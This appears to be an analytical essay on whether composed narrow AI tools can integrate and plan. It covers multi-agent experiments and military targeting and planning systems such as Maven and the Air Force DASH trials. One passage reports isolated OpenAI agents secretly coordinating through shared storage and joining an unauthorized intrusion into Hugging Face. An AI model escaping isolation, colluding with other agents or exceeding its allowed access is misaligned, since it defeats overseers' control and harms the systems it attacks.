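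Real agents don't succeed at every goal in such a large set. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the estimates recovered from their behaviour were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided *δ* is below one half. Cifuentes also claims an extension to agents that see only part of their environment, which would bring the theorem closer to the situation of a staff working from intelligence reports.

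In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) narrow the requirement to individual transitions. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal can't stay within any fixed failure rate once goals become long enough. They also show that an agent that performs well on goals that depend on a particular transition must have an accurate model of that transition, but not necessarily of any others. A composite that reliably moves convoys across rivers must therefore contain good information about bridges and roads, but could be completely wrong about wells.

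None of these papers is about composites of narrow tools, but the theorem applies to such composites if they meet its conditions. In the theorem, an agent is any rule that turns a history and a goal into an action, whatever is inside it, so the whole composite can be the agent, including any people in it. The required model may then be spread across several components. Suppose the analysis tool estimates that a strike on the bridge would succeed with probability 0.8, and the logistics tool calculates that losing the bridge means a 6-hour detour. A fixed program that multiplies these two numbers would act on an expected detour of 4.8 hours, though neither tool stores that figure.

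This is compatible with Drexler's architecture, since the theorem doesn't require any single component to hold the whole model or to be a general agent. But the theorem does limit what a thin coordinating layer can achieve when its tools contain too little knowledge. Effects that cross from one tool's subject to another's, such as a strike that strands a convoy, have to be represented somewhere in the composite. In the examples above, a person did this by listing the bridge as a shared variable or writing down which facts a strike makes false.

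The theorem also doesn't settle how a composite acquires such information. Richens and colleagues note that training an agent to handle many long tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and that some domains may be too unpredictable for anyone to do this. Their environment has a fixed set of states from the start, so the theorem doesn't cover the step the staff found hardest, recognising that the town's wells had become part of the problem.

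## What experiments with composed AI systems show

Researchers have built many systems that join AI components, though few consist only of narrow tools. To judge what each system shows about planning, we need to know what integrated its components and who divided the work. A system can complete a very long job without planning anything if its developers wrote the plan beforehand.

### A strategist and a negotiator

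In 2022, researchers at Meta described CICERO, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Each of the game's seven players controls a European power in the years before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. Agreements aren't binding, so players have to predict which allies will keep their word.

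CICERO split this work between several components. One model, trained on human games, predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. A planning engine then searched for orders that would do well against those predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. The engine passed its choice to a dialogue model as an "intent", which listed the moves CICERO planned to make and the moves it would try to get the recipient to make. The dialogue model wrote a message to match, and filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or revealed too much. The process repeated whenever another player replied.

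In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta's researchers decided how to divide the work among the components, and a fixed program connected them. The planning engine chose the moves, and the messages had to support those moves.

CICERO was an agent, because it chose its orders for their effects on the game, but it was far from general. It is good evidence that purpose-built parts can handle strategic integration, including replanning, inside a closed game. Diplomacy has a complete list of legal orders, exact rules for their results and a fixed measure of success, and the researchers had about 40,000 recorded games with dialogue to train on. A military staff at war has none of these advantages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al.,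 2024) reports two dozen later games in which CICERO consistently outplayed people but struggled with persuasion and deception, so its success came more from its strategy than from its negotiation.

### A million steps without an error

Outside games, the first obstacle to joining many AI steps is compounding error. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single mistake ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 1,000-step job succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

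The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time in a 2025 analysis, which *Agent Economics* (2026) summarises. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Better models have longer half-lives, but the success rate still falls exponentially with task length unless the system can find and repair its mistakes.

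Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a way of correcting errors. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

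It gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Each call received the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. MAKER asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the accepted move is correct with probability

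1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If *p* were 0.99, a lead of three votes would give the million-step job about a 34% chance of success, and a lead of four would give it about 99%. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was below 1%, so a lead of three was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the cost of very long jobs manageable.

Small steps make the voting practical. If each call had to make 1,000 moves, separate calls would almost never produce the same correct sequence, and with *p* at 0.99, reaching the same lead would take roughly 23,000 times as much computation.

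Voting removes only errors that differ from one call to the next. MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens (word fragments), because these often came from confused reasoning that other calls might repeat. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. If the staff asked ten copies of a model whether to destroy the bridge without mentioning Thursday's convoy, all ten could give the same wrong answer, and voting would not catch it.

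In MAKER, a fixed program handled integration by passing along the positions and counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues had already done the planning themselves by defining each step as one move and putting the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt. They say they were testing execution and left out the insight needed to find a strategy. The result therefore shows that a composed system can carry out a plan but leaves open whether it can make one.

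The strategy used for the puzzle was the one that language models most often suggested when nobody gave them one, so a model could probably have supplied it. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which some agents split a problem into two simpler ones and others voted on the proposed splits. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but the experiment was preliminary, and arithmetic has well-known ways of dividing up a problem. The agents also didn't have to discover that the job had grown to include something new, such as the wells in a town.

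### Where extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. It tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The agents had the same tools and prompts, and each team had roughly the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each team member had less computing power to use.

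In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a simple program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a language model acted as orchestrator, dividing up the task, checking the results and combining them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the agents talk to each other directly. The researchers chose the structure each time, so no system decided for itself whether a task needed a team.

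| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting plans in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, teams did about as well as single agents, with a mean change of −0.3%, but this average combines two very different cases.

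For financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. This centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. The arrangement resembles the financial report in the patchwork AGI hypothesis, but the agents ran on the same kinds of model with different instructions, so the gain came from working in parallel.

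The Minecraft tasks, which Kim and colleagues classify as sequential planning, required an agent to turn raw materials into a particular object. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on the crafting grid and crafting it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The other two agents used up the budget on messages, and the success rate fell from 57% to 28%.

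So this loss came largely from dividing a task that should have stayed whole. The orchestrators, which were general language models, failed at the first function of integration. A better orchestrator might have given the whole job to one agent. The 39–70% losses are also weak evidence about how teams would plan a river crossing over several days, because the tasks were short crafting problems.

MAKER's success on a much longer sequence is compatible with these losses. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the moves before it, but the positions of the disks contain all the information the next call needs. MAKER also generated at least three answers for every move, whereas Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed. Splitting a sequence seems to work when the state is easy to pass on, the strategy is already known and the system has the budget to check each step.

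Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help less once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the term in their statistical model that directly represents it, an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, became less certain when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The table also contains exceptions. Some teams improved on a single agent's 63% success rate for office tasks, while centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line work, even though the single agent succeeded on only 34% of those tasks.

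Larger teams also need more conversation. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the average number of turns. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. They also found that when total computation was fixed, each agent had too little to reason well once a team grew beyond three or four agents. The curve may not apply to teams that communicate more efficiently, for example by exchanging short structured records instead of paragraphs.

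### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues' most quoted figures are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The factor is an estimate, based on the tokens the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that teams without a coordinator made 17 times as many mistakes. The effect on finished tasks was far smaller. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, centralised teams on 54% and independent teams on 63%.

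A simple model shows why a central check helps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers *n* agents that each handle one part of a job and each make an error with probability *p*. A coordinator catches each error with probability *d*, and the job fails if any error gets through. If the errors are independent, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

With four agents and *p* at 0.1, the job fails 34% of the time if nobody checks the work. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors reduces this to about 10%, the same as the failure rate of a single agent doing one part. In this model, a team's failure rate is at most *n* times that of one agent. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, which confirms that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

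The coordinator can have a high *d* without being a general model. For the staff at the river, a short program could compare the strike list with the convoy routes and catch every clash over a crossing, much as the checking programs in LLM-Modulo do. Its *d* would be close to 1 for that kind of error and 0 for any kind that nobody had programmed it to recognise. A language model would probably miss some clashes but notice a few unexpected problems.

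Central checking had its largest measured effect on omissions, in which an agent left out something the work had already established. Centralised teams made such omissions in 8.3% of cases, against 24.1% for independent teams. The orchestrators helped maintain a shared understanding of the work as well as checking individual answers. More communication was not always better. Hybrid teams, which had the most channels of communication, also had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

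### Why teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways that teams of agents fail, based on experts' analysis of about 150 records of teams at work. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. The researchers then used this list to label 1,642 records from seven systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Some of the systems, such as MetaGPT, followed a sequence of roles that people had written in advance, while others, such as Magentic-One, used a language model as orchestrator.

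Many of the failures involve the five functions of integration. Agents repeated completed steps, lost track of earlier conversation, restarted discussions or accepted work that nobody had tested properly. But the failure rates don't show that teams are worse than single agents, since a single agent might also have failed at many of the same tasks. The rates are also weak evidence about current systems, because the models were from the period between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The list of failures is more useful, because later researchers have kept finding examples of them.

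*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from teams of agents that estimated the probabilities of events. In a pipeline team, an early stage passed on weak evidence, and later stages turned it into a confident forecast without checking it. In a team whose members criticised one another, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A third team sought consensus and settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. Each is a single case, but they show that agreement between agents is not good evidence that they are right.

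The pipeline failure could also occur in a staff that uses no language models. Suppose the analysis tool estimates from one blurred photograph that the enemy's reserves are on the north road, but passes on only the location. The targeting tool would treat this uncertain estimate as a fact. If the record included the analysis tool's confidence and its source, a later component or a person could check the estimate.

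Most of these experiments put the agents in one workspace with one client. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations and keep their own private information. It finds that some of the failures Cemri and colleagues described get worse in this setting and that others change their meaning, because an agent can faithfully serve its own client by doing something that harms another's. The loss of a shared conversation history can't occur here, because these agents never had one. A staff that bought its tools from four rival companies might therefore face problems that the agent teams in laboratory experiments did not.

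Few direct replications have used current models. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on newer models, but only on the web-research benchmark, where their predicted success rates for teams were off by about six percentage points on average. It is therefore unclear whether teams of current models still lose as much performance on sequential planning.

Other recent evidence suggests that coordination remains the weaker skill. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites Ord (2026) and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) as showing that adding agents gives roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. It also cites a September 2026 interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. According to Brown, agents trained as a team readily fall into working separately instead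 of learning to divide the labour.

Agents have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of organisational control. It is also evidence that general models can assign work and share information without a designed orchestrator, although these agents' coordination was based on a false belief about how their work would be graded.

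### Small models as orchestrators

In nearly all of these teams, a general model or a person did the hardest parts of the integration. *ToolOrchestra* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong, tested a narrow integrator more directly by training a small model only to coordinate and letting it call on more capable tools.

Their orchestrator had 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, far fewer than the leading models of the time. For each problem, it could reason, search the web, run code or send a question to another model, including specialised mathematics models and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. It then read the result and chose the next step. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, low cost and following the user's preferences about which tools to use.

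On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the system scored 37.1%, while GPT-5 scored 35.1% and cost about 2.5 times as much. On two other benchmarks, it beat GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost. It also worked with tools it had not been trained on.

This shows that the component that decides what happens next can be much smaller than the components it directs. The orchestrator may not have been narrow, though. The researchers started from a language model trained on a broad range of text, so it could follow instructions in many subjects before it was trained to coordinate. It could also hand the most difficult reasoning to a general model, so a better test would remove every general model from its list of tools. The users supplied the problems and the researchers supplied the tools, but the orchestrator worked out the order of the steps, which MAKER did not have to do.

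Kim and colleagues' experiments with mixed teams partly support the idea that orchestrators can be weaker than the agents they direct. On the web-research benchmark, a weak orchestrator with strong agents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak agents, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, it also beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. With OpenAI's and Google's models, it did worse than the all-strong team. In a wider set of combinations, centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below all-strong ones. The "weak" orchestrators, such as GPT-5 nano, were again general language models.

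A coordinator may need less skill for web research than for military planning. If one search fails, it can order another, and a useless result does no lasting damage. A military coordinator has to recognise beforehand that destroying a bridge will strand a convoy. Neither *ToolOrchestra* nor the mixed-team experiments tested many decisions in which one specialist's success prevents another's.

### Competence and coordination

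Imas and colleagues offer a way to think about why skilled agents don't always make productive teams. In their economic model, competence is how good the members of an organisation are at its tasks, and coordination is how well they work together as it grows. If a team has *m* members with combined competence *L* and average coordination *c*, each member produces

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

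The middle term is the benefit of dividing work more finely, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the balance between building on colleagues' work and spending attention on them. When *c* is below 1, this balance is negative and gets worse as the team grows. Output per member is highest where the next small gain from dividing the work exactly equals the next small loss from coordination, which happens at a team size of

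1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

At *c* = 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so doubling every member's skill doubles the output at every size but leaves the best size at 6. Better coordination raises the best size to 34 at *c* = 0.95 and 174 at *c* = 0.99. When *c* is above 1, output per member keeps rising however large the team becomes.

In the paper's example, six people work on a software product. Three are coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and three are writers, with the reverse. Each person alone has a competence of only 1.8, because the formula for *L* gives heavy weight to the weaker skill. Because their skills are complementary, the team averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5, nearly three times that of any member, although no one's individual skills have improved.

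Now suppose a coordinator joins with a skill of only 1 at both tasks but a coordination score of 0.97. The average coordination of the seven members becomes (6 × 0.75 + 0.97)/7 = 0.781, the best team size rises to 7, and total output rises from about 83 to 91. So a member who would be the least productive working alone can still improve the team, which is roughly what *ToolOrchestra*'s small orchestrator seems to do.

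By the same formula, a seventh specialist would raise total output to about 95, so the example doesn't show that a coordinator is the best addition. The coordinator is worth hiring in the example because the supply of specialists is fixed, but a firm can copy a software tool as often as it likes. However, adding another copy of one of the staff's four tools would help little if they lacked a component that could relate targeting to supply.

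All of this is theory, not measurement. Imas and colleagues chose the value 1.75 and the coordination scores to make the example concrete, and they say their scenarios are not empirical forecasts. Kim and colleagues found that teams running one of Google's older models did best with seven agents, which matches the example only by coincidence.

The model also assigns each team member a number for coordination and averages them. In a real system, the orchestrator has a particular position, and a bad orchestrator can ruin the work of excellent specialists, which an average would not reveal. Imas and colleagues deliberately leave out what the coordinator does, so their formula can show how valuable a better integrating part would be, but not whether anyone could build it as a narrow tool.

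## How military staffs join targeting, logistics and planning tools

Several armed forces now use AI tools much like the four at the river. In the systems whose workings are public, a shared database and a fixed workflow carry results from one tool to the next, and officers resolve any conflicts between the results. Language models have recently begun to do some of the analysis and drafting between tools.

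### Maven's shared picture

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, starting with image recognition. At the time, it had far more images than its analysts could review. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Maven's models label possible targets in drone video and satellite images, and analysts check the results. Each model is a narrow tool and was not very reliable at first. In one set of tests, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

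The Maven Smart System, a software platform that came out of the project, handles the steps after detection. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Many military sensors use incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The platform puts everything on one map, so it supplies much of the shared picture that the river staff lacked.

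In public demonstrations, a yellow box appears around a possible target. The user selects it, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result through the feeds that showed the target. The tools therefore exchange a labelled location, a ranked list of weapons, an order and a damage assessment as structured records. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections from one to another.

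With this ranking, the staff at the river would see which aircraft could destroy the bridge soonest. The ranking accounts for each aircraft's own fuel, but none of the demonstrated criteria covers a convoy that needs to cross the bridge on Thursday. An officer looking at the map might notice the conflict, but the ranking wouldn't show it.

Maven is now spreading into supply. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among Maven's newer uses. Stanley also said that the recent war with Iran had highlighted the need for a better view of the munitions inventory. Targeting and supply are linked because faster targeting uses up munitions sooner, leaving fewer for later strikes. Stanley's remark suggests that staffs had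 a more complete view of targets than of the weapons used against them.

Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of them probably use it as much for office work as for targeting. The Marine Corps, for example, has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

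### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised the whole process of finding possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones, setting priorities, assigning targets to firing units and shooting. The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with a cell of roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

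The hundred-to-one comparison is loose because one figure comes from an exercise and the other from a war, and Probasco doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. Her evidence came from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and from a visit to one development exercise. The phrase "benefitted from" may also include people who supported the Iraq cell but weren't part of it. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* omits that ambiguity and states that 20 soldiers can complete tasks that once required 2,000.

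Not all of the saving came from AI. The system gave artillery staffs direct access to satellite images and sent approval requests through the chain of command digitally. Either change would save labour even if people still found every target by eye.

People outside the cell also did some of the integration. At least 21 companies took part, and a contractor, ECS Federal, was responsible for adding and removing developers and making their products work together. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. The count of 20 people in the cell presumably excludes these outside engineers. The study is good evidence that a small staff with joined tools can do far more than without them, but people still connected the tools, chose the targets and approved the strikes.

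### Language models in Maven

Palantir later added language models, which staff use through assistants that work with Maven's data. It used Anthropic's Claude, the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the agency credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS takes both figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and neither has a published method.

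In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, sensors on a drone detected objects, Maven stored the detections, and an agent built on a general language model recommended possible next steps. An image-recognition model can't recommend next steps, because the right one depends on what the staff is trying to achieve. The general model therefore takes over part of the work of breaking down goals and replanning.

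How far this went in the Iran war is less clear. Republic World reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance. CSIS, the stronger source, says only that news reports described the Pentagon as using Claude through Maven. Summarising detections for an analyst helps to maintain the shared picture, but ranking targets by importance amounts to proposing a value for something like *w*, which the staff at the river had to choose itself.

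In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

### Thunderforge and campaign planning

Unlike Maven, which began with individual targets, Thunderforge starts with whole campaigns. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the programme in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would combine AI agents from Scale AI, language models from Microsoft, and Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril that merges data from drones and other sensors. According to Defense One (2025), the first users were to be the US commands for Europe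 and the Indo-Pacific, which would use it for tasks including campaign development and "theater-wide resource allocation".

According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, agents run simulated wargames and use the results to refine proposed courses of action. This resembles the earlier design in which a language model suggested plans and separate programs checked them, except that a wargame can only estimate how well a plan would do, not certify that it will work. Like those programs, a wargame accounts only for the factors someone has included in it.

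Indo-Pacific Command planned to try the tools in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quotes Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, as saying that the command had not used online AI tools in this way before. All of these accounts describe intentions, so they can't show how well Thunderforge plans, but they do show that its designers gave much of the integration to general language models and left the decisions to human staff.

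### One decision at a time

The US Air Force has tried something closer to Drexler's design office by dividing command into small decisions so that companies could build a separate tool for each. *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, published by the service, presents this as an answer to the common view that command decisions are too intricate to define and depend on human intuition. The resulting Transformational Model contains 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop. One is whether an object should become a target, the next is which weapon is best, and each result feeds into a later decision. A list from AFCEA, a defence electronics association, includes "apply priorities", which would use a value such as *w*.

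The service began testing tools for these decisions in Las Vegas in April 2025, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) records. It called the trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second and third trials, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built the tools, and military crews worked on simulated problems:

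| Trial | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Choose weapons for given targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Write complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software in DASH-2 produced options about 400 times faster than people. The general who presented the results said that some of the plans weren't viable and had subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both could be true, since people working quickly also make mistakes. Henley adds that changing a single algorithm would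 have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

The DASH-3 figures, from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best of several tools with the typical performance of people, which favours the software. The official claim of "up to 90% faster" is hard to reconcile with the reported times, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes, and the reported time is under one.

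Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, described further limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for other domains, and they worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot some of it.

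The company behind the 97% tool had prepared those pages by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its program could use. That guidance included the commander's intent, so people had done some of the hardest work of turning a goal into tasks before timing began. The crews had no comparable preparation.

The simulation couldn't fully handle weather, so human organisers announced events such as airfield closures. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for a working staff. The tools also covered only one of the 13 decisions. If software had an independent 97% chance of getting each decision right, it would get all 13 right about 67% of the time.

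### Three tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of these tools in a trial called MASH, the closest of these military cases to a composite of narrow tools. In the chain that Henley describes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, the first tool recommended actions that a commander could take against a target. The second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third added supporting forces and timing to make complete courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that different companies built the three tools in each simulation.

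A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the companies' tools. Officials called it an orchestrator, but described it as a way for the tools to exchange data, names and definitions. It seems to have been a fixed program, since nothing in their accounts suggests that it was an AI model choosing which tool to call next. The order of the tools came from the Transformational Model, which people had written. Some of the tools may not have been narrow, because Ohlund had discussed the risks of language models after DASH-3.

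One captain said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The plans also improved in the second week, after crews reported problems to developers sitting directly behind them. The Air Force was still analysing the data when it announced these results, so the captain's estimate is the best available measure of speed.

Such an increase could create more work for whoever coordinates the plans, since any two plans might conflict and six plans form 15 pairs. For example, the best plans for two targets might both need the same refuelling aircraft at noon. Each plan could be judged workable on its own, and none of the three functions, as Henley describes them, compares plans for different targets. A fixed program could easily detect such conflicts between aircraft on a common schedule, but it could not detect a conflict caused by a dependence that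 nobody had recorded.

Crews still made the final tactical decisions. Ohlund compared the software to a staff officer who prepares a "menu of decisions" for a general, and Drexler expects people to keep strategic choices in almost exactly this way. The Air Force ran another two-week trial in July 2026, according to its *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that a government-owned orchestrator again ran competing companies' tools.

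### How long people have to check

Human approval contributes to the integration only if people have time to find mistakes. Army leaders hoped Maven would help units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If every decision needed both an analyst and an approving officer, that would fall to 36 seconds. The hourly rate was a goal, not a measurement, but it shows how quickly review time shrinks as the tools speed up.

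In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, checking either tool's output would take more than 100 hours. A crew would look at only the first few for each problem, so the program that ranked the solutions would have rejected nearly all of them without anyone seeing them.

The figures from Iran are harder to interpret because they show a very high rate of strikes but not how long anyone spent on a particular one. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and Terrill cites officials' figure of more than 2,000 in 96 hours. Many reviewers could work at once, and staffs had probably studied some of the targets long before the war.

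Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Israeli military used one AI system to recommend targets for air strikes and another, Fire Factory, to organise the raids. For targets the military had already approved, Fire Factory calculated the munitions required, assigned the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule. Going by that description, it joined targeting to scheduling more tightly than the demonstrated version of Maven did. However, its designers had chosen which dependencies to include, and a military official told Bloomberg that people vetted each target and each plan.

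In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The article also put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. If 100 names on a list of 1,000 were wrong and nearly all belonged to men, that check would remove almost none of them, even though a person approved every strike.

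The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the matter. A description of the software alone couldn't settle it either, because the disagreement is about how people used the output.

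### What would show tools integrating themselves

In each of these systems, people or general models did at least some of the integration. Narrow tools greatly increased how much a staff could produce, and language models have begun to take over parts of the staff's work, but neither development shows that narrow tools can integrate one another.

The Air Force could test this directly by extending MASH to all 13 decisions. The test would use only tools built for one kind of task, connected by a fixed program. People would supply the objective and a value for *w*, then leave the plan alone until the software had finished. The organisers would plant conflicts that the programmers hadn't listed, such as a strike that cut off another unit's fuel, and change the objective halfway through. A staff with equal time to prepare would work on the same scenario without the tools. The organisers would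 count how many conflicts each side caught before issuing orders and how many of its plans survived the change. They would also need to count the hours engineers spent preparing the data, because human integration could otherwise go unnoticed, as it partly did in DASH-3.

If the narrow system matched the staff at catching conflicts its programmers had not foreseen, that would be strong evidence that integration doesn't require a general model. The result would add little to what is already known about simple rules if the system caught only the conflicts they had foreseen. Repeating the trial with a language model in place of the fixed program would show how much generality adds.

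Claude's removal from Maven might allow a rough version of that last comparison, if some staffs kept the image-recognition tools and the shared map but had no language model for a while. That period may be too short to measure any difference. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the department will never again depend on a single model, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

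## Whether the assembled system pursues goals of its own

Software could integrate the staff's tools well without having a goal, or badly while having one. Researchers have proposed tests for goals, and the verdict depends on how developers join the tools. Compare three versions of the staff at the river:

- A pipeline runs each tool once on Monday and sends out the resulting orders. Its developers entered beforehand how many hours each kind of strike delays the enemy.
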